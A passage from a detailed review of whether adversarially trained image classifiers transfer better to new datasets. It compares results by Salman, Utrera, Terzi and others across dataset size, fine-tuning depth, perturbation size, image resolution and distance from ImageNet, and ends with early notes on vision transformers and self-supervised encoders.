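| 3,200 | 74.31 | 85.55 | +11.24 | 22.94 | 83.77 | 87.56 | +3.79 |
| 6,400 | 82.63 | 90.46 | +7.83 | 83.87 | 87.28 | 90.91 | +3.63 |
| 12,800 | 88.70 | 92.86 | +4.16 | 92.44 | 91.95 | 93.20 | +1.25 |
| 25,600 | 92.24 | 94.36 | +2.12 | 94.93 | 93.93 | 94.92 | +0.99 |
| All (73,257 / 50,000) | 95.33 | 96.02 | +0.69 | 96.53 | 95.36 | 95.86 | +0.50 |

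On SVHN, the gap widens from 14 points at 100 images to 25 at 400 and then narrows to less than one. CIFAR-10 follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The gap has to shrink as both models approach 100% accuracy, but the robust model's percentage reduction in errors also shrinks. On SVHN, it makes 44% fewer errors than the standard model at 3,200 images and 15% fewer on the full dataset. On CIFAR-10, the reduction falls from 23% to 11%.

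On SVHN, the robust model does about as well with 400 labelled images as the standard one does with 1,600. On CIFAR-10, it does as well with 1,600 as the standard one does with 3,200.

Across six datasets and ten sizes, the robust model scores higher in 59 of 60 comparisons. The exception is Fashion-MNIST with 25,600 images, where the standard model leads by 0.18 points. The robust model leads on all six full datasets, by 0.21 to 0.75 points, but each gap comes from a single run, so any one of them could be noise. All 60 comparisons also use the same two source networks, so luck in those networks' ImageNet training could have played a part, as it could in Salman and colleagues' study.

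On the full SVHN dataset, the network trained from scratch beats both pretrained ones. The comparison is unfair to pretraining because the pretrained networks had to keep most of their ImageNet layers unchanged. But it does show that a ResNet-50 can learn to recognise house numbers from 73,257 labelled images without any features from ImageNet.

### Faster learning

Utrera and colleagues also found that robust models learn faster. With 3,200 target images, the robust model was ahead on all six datasets after 11 passes through the data. The benefits were largest on SVHN and KMNIST, which the researchers consider the least similar to ImageNet.

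The amount of data and the amount of training are hard to separate in this experiment. The batch size was 128, so a subset of 100 images fits in one batch, and 100 passes through it give only 100 weight updates. The full SVHN dataset gives about 86,000. A model that learns faster would do better on small subsets even if it didn't need fewer images. Learning speed probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which is still 11 points on SVHN with 3,200 images after 150 passes, or 3,750 updates.

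All the models also used the same learning rate of 0.1, ten times the larger of the two rates that Salman and colleagues tried. If this rate suited the robust features better, it would exaggerate their advantage in both speed and accuracy. Tuning the rate separately for each model and subset size would show whether it did.

### How much of the network to retrain

Utrera and colleagues got their best results for all four source models by retraining one or three blocks. Retraining nine blocks or only the output layer gave lower accuracy. The high learning rate may have hurt the nine-block runs. *K for the Price of 1* (Mudrarkarta, Sandler and colleagues, 2018), a paper on adapting networks by changing very few parameters, explains that a small rate is usually chosen for fine-tuning a whole network because a large one can make it forget its starting point.

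Terzi and colleagues compared robust and standard models at three depths of retraining. They trained two ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100, one of them adversarially with an ℓ2 limit of 1, and adapted both to four full target datasets. At the shallowest depth, they retrained the linear classifier and the batch normalisation layer just before it. They then repeated the experiment with every batch normalisation layer trainable, and again with all weights trainable. Each cell below gives the robust score, the standard score and the gap.

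| Target dataset | Classifier and last batch normalisation | Classifier and all batch normalisation | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 70.61 / 55.60 (+15.01) | 91.34 / 91.12 (+0.22) | 96.63 / 96.60 (+0.03) |
| MNIST | 94.96 / 79.46 (+15.50) | 98.33 / 97.75 (+0.58) | 99.24 / 99.22 (+0.02) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.85 / 76.10 (+8.75) | 89.22 / 88.65 (+0.57) | 92.58 / 91.78 (+0.80) |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.47 / 80.18 (−5.71) | 85.67 / 87.80 (−2.13) | 94.82 / 95.20 (−0.38) |

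With shallow fine-tuning, the gap on SVHN is 15 points even though the classifier had 73,257 training images. A large training set therefore doesn't close the gap by itself, and some of the pretrained network also has to be free to change.

Most of the narrowing on SVHN happens when the batch normalisation layers become trainable. In a convolutional network, each layer applies many small filters to its input, and the output of one filter across the image is called a channel. Batch normalisation rescales each channel x:

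$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. After training, the network uses long-run averages instead. The scale γ and the shift β are learned parameters. In a ResNet, the next operation on many channels sets negative values to zero, so β controls how strongly a filter must respond for its output to pass on. A γ near zero practically switches the filter off.

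Retraining γ and β therefore changes how the network combines its filters, but not the filters themselves. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, count about 53,100 of these parameters in an ImageNet ResNet-50, or only 0.21% of the total. Yet retraining them raises the standard network's score on SVHN by 35.5 points and the robust network's by 20.7, which leaves the two scores almost equal.

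Mudrarkarta and colleagues found a similar effect in an ordinary ImageNet network, Inception V3. Retraining only its last layer gave 55% accuracy on Cars and 45.9% on Aircraft. Retraining the scales and shifts as well, about 36,000 extra parameters, raised accuracy to 81% and 70.7%.

They explain this with a limit on what any last layer can do. If a linear classifier gives two images the same label, it gives that label to every point on the straight line between their feature vectors. They use the term folding for when earlier layers map two very different kinds of image to almost the same features. No linear classifier can then separate the two kinds. They showed in a small artificial network with one input that changing a single shift in an earlier layer can undo a fold.

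Mudrakarta and colleagues also report that when only the last layer is trained, letting the batch normalization statistics μ and σ adapt to the target data gives much lower accuracy than keeping them fixed. Salman and colleagues let them adapt, which may partly explain why their standard baselines were so low. Terzi and colleagues' shallow scores could have the same problem if their frozen layers kept updating these statistics.

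### Information present and information easy to read out

The SVHN results suggest that much of the gap reflects how easily a classifier can extract the relevant information from the features. The standard network's filters can support 91% accuracy on house numbers, but a linear classifier using its unmodified last-layer features reaches only 56%. The robust network's features are easier to use without adjustment.

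Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this difference mathematically. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader without the key or enough computing power can't use it. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the reader can apply. The uncertainty about a label Y that remains after seeing X is the smallest average log loss that any rule f in V achieves:

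$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

The usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers this uncertainty:

$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid X)$$

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information, which no processing of X can increase. But processing such as decryption can increase usable information when V contains only simple rules. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes the same pattern inside image classifiers. Linear classifiers predict the labels better from later layers than from earlier ones, even though later layers can't contain more information about the image.

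In Terzi and colleagues' experiment, deeper retraining gives a network more possible rules for classifying the target images. The robust network does much better on SVHN with the shallowest retraining, but the networks are practically equal when retraining goes deeper. A low score from a linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the relevant information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point about using linear classifiers to study networks.

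Terzi and colleagues also base their theory on access. They argue that ordinary training only requires a network to make information irrelevant to its task inaccessible to its classifier, not to destroy it. They expected adversarial training to preserve more of what a different task might need.

But the improvement from retraining batch normalisation doesn't prove that the standard network already contained good features for house numbers. Frankle and colleagues froze networks at their random initial weights and trained only the scales and shifts. A 110-layer ResNet reached 69.5% on CIFAR-10 this way, and an 866-layer one reached 82%. Scales and shifts can evidently build useful features out of almost any large collection of filters, even untrained ones.

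Pretrained filters still help. When Mudrarkarta and colleagues trained the scales, shifts and last layer of a small network on ImageNet, they got 47.8% with filters from an object detector and 20% with random filters. Adapting a ResNet-50 with random filters to SVHN in the same way as Terzi and colleagues' networks would show how much of the 91% depends on pretraining. Without that control, the result shows that the standard network can supply good features after a small adjustment, but not that it had them beforehand.

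A more flexible classifier on top of the frozen features may not help as much as changing the earlier layers. Shafahi and colleagues added hidden layers above the features of their robust ImageNet model. One extra layer raised accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training images from 88.84% to 100%, but accuracy on new images didn't improve until they added regularisation.

### Is easy read-out what "better features" means?

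A defender of robust features can reply that easy read-out is what makes features good. Raw pixels contain at least as much information as any features computed from them, so if only the presence of information mattered, no network could improve on pixels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) likewise argue in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the best representation is the one from which a predictor can be learned most efficiently. One measure they propose is the number of labelled examples needed to reach a chosen loss.

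Utrera and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this measurement, using accuracy instead of loss. To reach 85% accuracy on SVHN, the robust model needs about 3,200 images, while the standard model needs between 6,400 and 12,800. The robust model's features are therefore more useful to someone with 3,000 labelled house numbers.

However, the ranking can change with the amount of data, as Whitney and colleagues illustrate with an artificial example. Each input is a string of d bits, labelled by whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong a fixed fraction of the time, so it is useful immediately but never becomes more accurate. The other is the raw string, which is of little use at first but allows perfect predictions once there are somewhat more than d examples. The noisy copy would therefore do better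 than the raw string in a test on a small dataset, but worse on a large one.

A milder reversal of this kind occurs with Utrera and colleagues' most robust ℓ∞ model, which has a limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, it is 2.9 points more accurate than the standard model with 1,600 training images but 3.6 points less accurate with 25,600, so its features are an advantage only when the sample is small.

The defender's reply therefore supports a limited version of the claim that robust features are better, namely that for some tasks they let a simple classifier learn more from fewer examples. It doesn't support the idea that networks with standard training lack what they need to solve those tasks. On SVHN, adjusting a fraction of a percent of the parameters closes almost the whole gap.

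### When the target resembles the source

Robust features do not transfer better to every task. Among networks trained on CIFAR-100, the robust one led by 15 points on SVHN, but the standard one led on CIFAR-10. Its lead there was 5.7 points with the shallowest fine-tuning, 2.1 when all batch normalisation was trainable and 0.4 when all weights were. With ResNet-18, Terzi and colleagues found that the standard network led by 7.6, 2.7 and 0.5 points in the same three settings. Shafahi and colleagues also found the standard network ahead for this pair of datasets, using wide ResNets and a different norm and retraining only the last layer.

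Terzi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets. Standard training specialises features for CIFAR-100 photographs, and these also suit CIFAR-10 photographs, while digits and clothes need different features. They also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained the linear layer on ImageNet photographs from CINIC-10, a dataset designed to resemble CIFAR-10. The standard network scored 84% and the robust one 80%.

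Image similarity can't be the only factor, because reversing the transfer changes the result. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, Terzi and colleagues' robust network leads by 9.2 points with the shallowest fine-tuning, 3.2 with all batch normalisation trainable and 0.5 with all weights trainable. They suggest that features learned from CIFAR-100's hundred classes cover most of what CIFAR-10 needs, but not the reverse.

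In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, however, the standard network outperformed the robust one in this direction too. The two groups' robust networks scored within about three points of each other on CIFAR-100, but Terzi and colleagues' standard network scored 14 points lower than Shafahi and colleagues'. Since the groups used different architectures, norms and training procedures, the asymmetry may come as much from an unusually weak standard baseline as from the number of source classes.

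## Perturbation size and fine detail in the target task

A ResNet-50 trained adversarially on ImageNet with ε = 3 beats the standard one by 15 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 11 on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species. Models trained with a smaller ε gain less on CIFAR-10 and lose little or nothing on Birdsnap. Whether robust models transfer better therefore depends on ε and the target dataset.

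### The best ε for each target

Salman and colleagues report that the best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and that values about ten times smaller tended to work better on their other datasets. The table shows fixed-feature accuracy for their ResNet-50 at five of the ten ε values they tried, and which of the ten scored highest.

| Target dataset | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | Best ε |
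|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 38.79 | 41.83 | 39.32 | 37.65 | 1 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 49.19 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 30.95 | 0.1 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 90.54 | 91.07 | 87.43 | 84.35 | 1 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 82.10 | 79.72 | 75.42 | 71.07 | 0.05 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 46.15 | 45.58 | 40.34 | 36.32 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 85.35 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 94.16 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 65.61 | 77.14 | 79.43 | 78.20 | 3 |
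| DTD (textures) | 68.14 | 68.21 | 63.97 | 59.59 | 57.68 | 0.01 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.26 | 89.70 | 86.49 | 83.85 | 0 |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.02 | 62.86 | 58.90 | 55.77 | 0.05 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.05 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 76.69 | 0.03 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 54.69 | 53.45 | 51.88 | 49.30 | 46.84 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets rises until ε = 3. On most of the other datasets, it hardly changes up to about ε = 0.1 and then falls. Between ε = 0 and ε = 5, it drops by 17 points on Birdsnap and 14 on Pets.

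The best perturbation size also depends on how the experimenter adapts the network. The reported optimum of 1 for CIFAR-100 fits full-network transfer, where three of the four main architectures peak at that value. With fixed features, all four peak at 3. For ResNet-50 on Aircraft and Caltech-101, the optimum is 1 with fixed features, but 0.05 and 0.03 respectively with full-network transfer.

Where the best ε is very small, its exact value means little. On Food, ResNet-50 scores 65.39% at ε = 0.01, 63.59% at 0.03 and 65.95% at 0.05, so the differences between neighbouring values are as large as any benefit from robustness. Outside CIFAR, the three targets with believable gains (Aircraft, Cars and Caltech-101) do best at ε = 0.5 or 1.

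### A one-pixel example

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best ε depends on how fine the details are that separate the target classes. They illustrate this with an artificial task in which images in the first class are completely black and images in the second are black except for one pixel with brightness d, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance between the two classes is d.

Suppose two images from different classes differ only in one pixel, by d = 0.4, or about 100 of the 255 brightness steps. A linear rule can separate the classes perfectly using that pixel alone, and Salman and colleagues would expect a standard network to transfer perfectly too, however small d is. But if a robust network's features stay constant when an image changes by up to ε = 0.5, both images get the same features. A classifier that receives only those features is then right 50% of the time, the same as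 chance. With ε = 0.1, the features can still differ because the images are 0.4 apart.

In this example the classes merge whenever d is below ε. If the features are constant around the images of both classes, the classes merge whenever d is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.25, for instance, an image whose pixel has brightness 0.2 is within ε of both classes, so it must share its features with both. Real robust networks are less extreme, because adversarial training only penalises changes that raise the loss on the source images. A network trained with ε = 3 can still distinguish some images less than 3 apart.

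The example also suggests why CIFAR images tolerate a large ε. They measure 32 by 32 pixels, and experimenters enlarge them to 224 by 224 for an ImageNet network. If the enlargement copies each pixel into a block of 7 by 7, the one-pixel difference of 0.4 becomes 49 differences of 0.4, and its ℓ2 length grows to √49 × 0.4 = 2.8. Classes that ε = 0.5 would have merged are now too far apart for it to affect. (Actual enlargement blends neighbouring pixels, which makes the factor somewhat smaller than seven.)

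This reasoning can explain why a large ε hurts performance on only some targets, but not why a robust network would ever do better than a standard one. The standard network in the example is already perfect, so a robust one can at best equal it.

### Shrinking every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels

Salman and colleagues had no direct measure of how fine the relevant details are, so they used image resolution as a rough substitute. They shrank the images of all twelve datasets to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, which blurred the images but left the objects and labels unchanged. They then repeated the transfer experiments with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The next table compares the standard ResNet-50 with the robust one at ε = 3, using fixed features.

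| Target dataset | Gap, original images | Standard, shrunk | Robust, shrunk | Gap, shrunk images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +2.05 | 15.87 | 28.59 | +12.72 |
| Birdsnap | −11.25 | 13.85 | 22.98 | +9.13 |
| Caltech-101 | −1.52 | 56.55 | 78.86 | +22.31 |
| Caltech-256 | −6.79 | 42.73 | 59.79 | +17.06 |
| Cars | −4.18 | 13.16 | 24.19 | +11.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | +15.16 | 79.63 | 94.81 | +15.18 |
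| CIFAR-100 | +21.49 | 58.01 | 79.50 | +21.49 |
| DTD (textures) | −8.55 | 41.28 | 43.83 | +2.55 |
| Flowers | −4.79 | 66.65 | 78.31 | +11.66 |
| Food | −6.59 | 36.46 | 46.45 | +9.99 |
| Pets | −8.38 | 53.98 | 69.43 | +15.45 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | −5.39 | 23.62 | 33.90 | +10.28 |

The robust network trails on nine of the twelve datasets with the original images but leads on all twelve with the shrunk ones. Its lead on Caltech-101 is then slightly larger than on CIFAR-100. The best ε for ResNet-50 also rises to between 1 and 5 on every dataset. The CIFAR scores barely change because those images were already 32 by 32.

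Shrinking the images lowers both networks' accuracy, but the robust network loses less. On Caltech-101 it loses 9 points, while the standard network loses 32. On Pets the losses are 13 and 37 points. Standard features appear to depend heavily on fine detail that the blurred images no longer contain, and robust features depend on it less. This gives a reason for robust networks to do better on coarse images, which the one-pixel example does not.

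Most of the standard network's disadvantage disappears when all its weights can adapt to the blur. With full-network transfer on the shrunk images, the robust ResNet-50 at ε = 3 leads on eight datasets, by at most 3.7 points (on Caltech-101), and trails by less than 0.6 points on the other four.

Utrera and colleagues also tested blurred versions of Caltech-101, retraining three blocks of a ResNet-50. When they reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels, the robust model with ε = 3 scored 83.7% and the standard one 79.1%. When they instead removed the highest 14% of spatial frequencies, which carry the finest detail, the scores were 85.3% and 80.7%. The robust model led by 4.6 points in both cases, which suggests that the loss of fine detail matters, rather than a side effect of resizing.

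Salman and colleagues presented their experiment as support for the fine-detail hypothesis but said it wasn't conclusive. One reason for caution is that blurring the target images removes detail and also makes them less like the sharp photographs on which both networks trained.

### Failures on fine-grained tasks

Terzi and colleagues, whose CIFAR-trained networks did better or worse depending on the target, ran a similar comparison with ImageNet as the source. They adapted a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one with ε = 3 to eleven targets. Several are fine-grained tasks, which require telling apart subtypes of one kind of thing, such as dog breeds. The first three columns of numbers show results after retraining only the classifier and the batch normalisation layer before it. The last column shows the gap after retraining all weights.

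| Target dataset | Robust | Standard | Gap | Gap, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 76.90 | 50.46 | +26.44 | +0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.94 | 64.48 | +13.46 | +1.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78 | 84.72 | +9.06 | +0.89 |
| MNIST (digits) | 98.03 | 93.91 | +4.12 | +0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 90.09 | 86.38 | +3.71 | +0.30 |
| Flowers | 93.15 | 95.48 | −2.33 | −0.37 |
| Aircraft | 33.81 | 36.72 | −2.91 | −4.17 |
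| Cars | 40.47 | 50.12 | −9.65 | −1.87 |
| Indoor (indoor scenes) | 63.06 | 72.84 | −9.78 | −4.78 |
| Birds (bird species) | 35.91 | 53.58 | −17.67 | −12.80 |
| Dogs (dog breeds) | 66.25 | 88.39 | −22.14 | −7.12 |

The robust model does better than the standard one on all five targets with tiny images and worse on all six with full-size photographs. Retraining all weights shrinks most of these gaps but reverses none of them.

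These results differ from Salman and colleagues' main comparison, where the best robust network had the higher fixed-feature score on all twelve datasets, mostly because of ε. Salman and colleagues chose the best ε for each target, while Terzi and colleagues used 3 throughout. At ε = 3, Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 also scores lower than the standard network on Cars and Flowers and higher on both CIFAR datasets. Of the targets the two studies share, they disagree only on Aircraft, where the gaps are +2.1 and −2.9.

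The loss on Dogs is harder to interpret because that dataset's photographs and breed labels come from ImageNet. Both source networks probably trained on many of the test photographs, so the standard network's score of 88.39% may partly measure how well it had fitted those particular images. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) note in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* that the Birds dataset also shares images with ImageNet, so the two largest losses are on the two targets with known overlap. The losses on Cars and Indoor, of almost 10 points each, are better evidence that robust features can be worse for a new task.

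The last column has its own weakness, because Terzi and colleagues used the same learning rate for every ImageNet transfer, while Li and colleagues found that the best rate depends strongly on the target. Li and colleagues compared effective learning rates, meaning the learning rate divided by one minus the momentum (a setting that carries over part of each previous update). For a standard ResNet-101, the best effective rate was 0.001 on Dogs and 1.0 on Aircraft. Terzi and colleagues started training at an effective rate of 0.1, which seems far too high for Dogs, since their standard network got 88.39% with almost everything frozen and only 83.34% after updating all its weights. Using the better of these two methods for each model, the gap on Dogs is −12.2 points instead of −7.1.

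### Distance from ImageNet

Terzi and colleagues explain these results the same way they explained those for their CIFAR-trained networks. They argue that a standard network's specialised features should help less the further the target is from the source dataset.

To rank targets by distance, they used a measure from Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*. The method passes the images through a trained network and averages the last-layer features of each class. Each class then becomes a pile of earth at the location of its average, with a size equal to its share of the images. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn the source's piles into the target's, where work is the amount moved times the distance moved:

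$$d(S,T)=\frac{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,\lVert g(s_i)-g(t_j)\rVert}{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}}$$

Here g(sᵢ) is the average feature vector of source class i, g(tⱼ) is that of target class j, and fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from class i to class j in the optimal plan. Cui and colleagues convert the distance d into a similarity score, e^(−0.01d), which is 1 for identical datasets.

Terzi and colleagues found that the robust model's advantage grew with distance. Similarity scores published elsewhere allow a partial check of this finding. For five of the fine-grained targets, Li and colleagues list the original scores, which Cui and colleagues computed with a network trained on JFT, a private Google image collection. Li and colleagues also computed their own scores with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet.

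| Target dataset | Similarity to ImageNet, JFT features | Similarity, ImageNet features | Transfer gap at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.619 | 0.862 | −22.14 |
| Birds | 0.563 | 0.860 | −17.67 |
| Indoor | – | 0.856 | −9.78 |
| Cars | 0.560 | 0.845 | −9.65 |
| Aircraft | 0.556 | 0.840 | −2.91 |
| Flowers | 0.525 | 0.844 | −2.33 |

The order of the gaps matches the first set of scores, and it matches the second except that Aircraft and Flowers swap places. This strongly supports the distance explanation, especially since all six targets consist of full-size photographs.

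Distance predicts the order of the gaps better than their sizes. The JFT scores, converted back to distances, are 57.4 for Birds, 58.7 for Aircraft and 64.4 for Flowers. The gap changes by 15 points from Birds to Aircraft, where distance rises by only 1.3, but by less than one point from Aircraft to Flowers, where distance rises by 5.7. Caltech-256 also fits poorly. Its similarity computed with ImageNet features is 0.892, higher than that of any dataset in the table, so distance would predict the largest loss there. But in Salman and colleagues' results at ε = 3, the robust ResNet-50 loses 6.8 points on Caltech-256, less than on Birdsnap, Pets or textures.

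Independent evidence supports the idea that standard features specialise. Cui and colleagues trained the same standard architecture, Inception-v3, on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with many bird species. After fine-tuning, the iNaturalist network was better on Birds (89.26% against 82.84%) and the ImageNet network was better on Dogs (84.19% against 78.46%). In both cases, training on a source dataset similar to the target task helped, and neither network was adversarially trained.

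### Which datasets separate the two explanations

A target dataset's distance from ImageNet and its dependence on fine detail often predict the same transfer result. Images of house numbers are unlike ImageNet photographs and are also small. Images of dog breeds are similar to ImageNet photographs, and the breeds differ from one another in subtle ways. Separating the two explanations requires targets with familiar content but little detail, or with unfamiliar content at the same resolution as ImageNet.

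On CIFAR-10, the robust network leads the standard one by 9 to 15 points with frozen features. Fine detail explains this better than difference in content does. If content were what mattered, the standard network should do better, because CIFAR-10's classes are common animals and vehicles, many of which are also in ImageNet. Utrera and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as close to ImageNet, while Terzi and colleagues count them among the targets that are quite different from it. Both descriptions are defensible, because the objects are similar but the images look different. The earth mover's distance doesn't separate these two kinds of difference, because it depends on network features, which can change with blur as well as with content.

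The shrunk version of Caltech-101 is a cleaner test of resolution because it has the same objects and labels as the original. Blurring alone moves the gap from −1.5 to +22.3 points. Low resolution is therefore enough to produce an advantage as large as those Salman and colleagues found for ResNet-50 on CIFAR, so their CIFAR results provide little evidence that robust features suit new kinds of object.

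Resolution can't explain all of the robust networks' advantage. Terzi and colleagues' CIFAR-trained networks learned from small images and moved to targets of about the same size. The robust network trained on CIFAR-10 led by 21.7 points on SVHN and 23.9 on MNIST when they retrained only the classifier and the last batch normalisation layer. The one trained on CIFAR-100 led by 15 points on SVHN but did worse than the standard network on CIFAR-10. With resolution held roughly constant, the robust networks gained most on digits, which have little in common with CIFAR photographs, and this supports the distance explanation. The 26-point gap from ImageNet to SVHN, the largest in either study, therefore probably reflects both unfamiliar content and low resolution.

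Flowers and Aircraft have sharp images but are relatively far from ImageNet, so the two explanations predict opposite results. In Terzi and colleagues' experiment, the robust model loses on both datasets, as the fine-detail explanation predicts, but by only 2 to 3 points, compared with 10 on Cars and Indoor, which are closer to ImageNet. Fine detail and distance from ImageNet both seem to contribute.

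The Aircraft result is hard to reconcile with the fine-detail explanation. Telling aircraft models apart should require subtle cues, which a robust network should need a very small ε to preserve. Yet Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 does best on Aircraft at ε = 1, and on Caltech-256, which has broad object categories, at ε = 0.05. Perhaps the features that distinguish aircraft are small parts with strong contrast, which a limited perturbation can't easily erase. Classes that look similar to a person aren't necessarily close in ℓ2 distance, and none of these studies measured that distance for real datasets.

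The evidence that fine-grained tasks benefit from detail in general is stronger. When Cui and colleagues raised the input size of an Inception-v3 from 299 to 560 pixels per side, its error rate on iNaturalist's 5,089 species fell from 29.9% to 25.4%. A loss on Birds or Birdsnap at ε = 3 is therefore unsurprising, but this result doesn't show that lost detail caused it.

### Wins at very small ε

On target tasks where a large ε hurts transfer, an adversarially trained model can still outperform a standard one if ε is small enough. That result is little evidence about robust features, because a model trained with such a small ε may be barely robust.

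Consider WRN-50-2, the ResNet-50 of double width. Among its ten versions, the one trained with ε = 0.03 has the highest fixed-feature scores on Birdsnap and Caltech-256. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by about a fiftieth of one brightness step. Standard networks already have some resistance to changes on this scale. Utrera and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 with a three-step attack and a limit of 3/32, about three times as large, and the network still classified 52.1% of ImageNet images correctly. (They don't name the norm for this test, but the numbers only make sense for ℓ2.)

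Training with ε = 0.03 didn't reduce clean accuracy either. WRN-50-2 reaches 77.26% on ImageNet at that value and 76.97% with standard training. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks usually lose accuracy because they discard non-robust features. If so, this network's accuracy gives no sign that it discarded any, and there is little reason to credit its higher transfer score to robust features that replaced them. The network could have exchanged some features for equally predictive ones, but the transfer score alone can't establish that.

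The gains from robust training are also inconsistent or small. On Birdsnap, the WRN-50-2 trained with ε = 0.03 scores 48.68%, compared with 47.54% for the standard network, but those trained with ε = 0.01 and 0.05 score 47.47% and 47.48%, slightly below it. An effect of robustness should not appear at 0.03 and vanish at the values on either side. On Caltech-256 the scores rise more smoothly, but the best is only 0.56 points above the standard network's.

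On CIFAR-10, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 increases fixed-feature accuracy by 7.0 points for ResNet-18, 5.7 for ResNet-50 and 5.5 for WRN-50-2, while ImageNet accuracy falls by about one point or less. The gain occurs in all three architectures and keeps growing with ε, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and even weak adversarial training must change the features somewhat. But the CIFAR-10 images are blurred, so less reliance on fine detail would be enough to produce this gain.

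## Does the result hold for transformers, self-supervised models and CLIP?

Adversarially fine-tuning the image-text model CLIP lowers its clean accuracy on almost every dataset, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where robust ResNets had some of their largest leads. There is less evidence on vision transformers and self-supervised models, because studies often compare robust models only with each other or measure accuracy only after adversarial training on the target task.

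### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and repeatedly updates each patch's features with a weighted mix of the features of other patches. The Swin transformer restricts this mixing to nearby patches. Both would be useful tests of the ResNet results because neither uses batch normalisation, whose shifting statistics may have weakened Salman and colleagues' standard baselines.

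In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) used six methods to adapt publicly available ViT-B/16 and Swin-B models to CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. Both models had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The table shows clean accuracy for three of the methods, all using unperturbed target images.

| What they retrained | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, Caltech-256 | Swin, CIFAR-10 | Swin, Caltech-256 |
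|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 89.57 | 82.85 | 90.33 | 85.01 |
| Classifier and biases (added constants) | 97.95 | 86.66 | 98.80 | 88.49 |
| All weights | 97.58 | 80.02 | 98.66 | 87.89 |

Retraining only the biases and the classifier raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than eight points, much as retraining the scales and shifts did for ResNets on SVHN. The ViT's accuracy on Caltech-256 varies by almost seven points with the adaptation method, so a fair comparison would have to adapt a standard ViT in the same ways. Hua and colleagues don't report scores for a standard ViT, so the transfer gap can't be calculated from their results. The linear scores on CIFAR-10 are slightly below the 91.8% that Kornblith and colleagues got from a standard ResNet-50. This doesn't suggest that robust transformers have an advantage, but the architectures and procedures differ too much for it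 to be evidence against one.

After adversarial fine-tuning, in which the target images are perturbed by up to 8/255, transformers that started out robust have higher clean accuracy than standard ones in all 24 comparisons (two architectures, two datasets and six methods). With a linear classifier on the frozen ViT, for example, the robust one scores 84.42% on CIFAR-10 and the standard one 52.99%.

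These gaps don't show that robust models transfer better under ordinary training. An attacker can drastically change a standard network's frozen features, so a classifier that must handle perturbed images can make little use of them, even if they are excellent on clean images. The robust ViT also loses about five points on CIFAR-10 when its linear classifier trains on perturbed images. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) compares faster and slower ways of adversarially fine-tuning a robust Swin-B. Both start from the same robust network, so the comparison isn't evidence about clean transfer either.

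### Self-supervised encoders

Self-supervised pretraining learns features without human labels. SimCLR, for instance, makes two "views" of each image by cropping it and changing its colours. It then trains an encoder, the network that computes the features, to give views of the same image similar features and views of different images dissimilar ones. An adversarial version perturbs the images to make this matching as hard as possible.

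Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, developed such a method, AdvCL, which uses four views:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(\tau_1(x),\,\tau_2(x),\,x+\delta,\,x_h;\,\theta\big)\right]$$

Here τ₁(x) and τ₂(x) are the usual two views, x + δ is an adversarially perturbed copy of the whole image, and x_h contains only the image's high spatial frequencies (its finest detail). The loss ℓ_CL is large when the four views have dissimilar features. The researchers added the high-frequency view partly because earlier work linked fine detail to good generalisation. This view might help if robust networks transfer badly to some tasks because they neglect fine detail.

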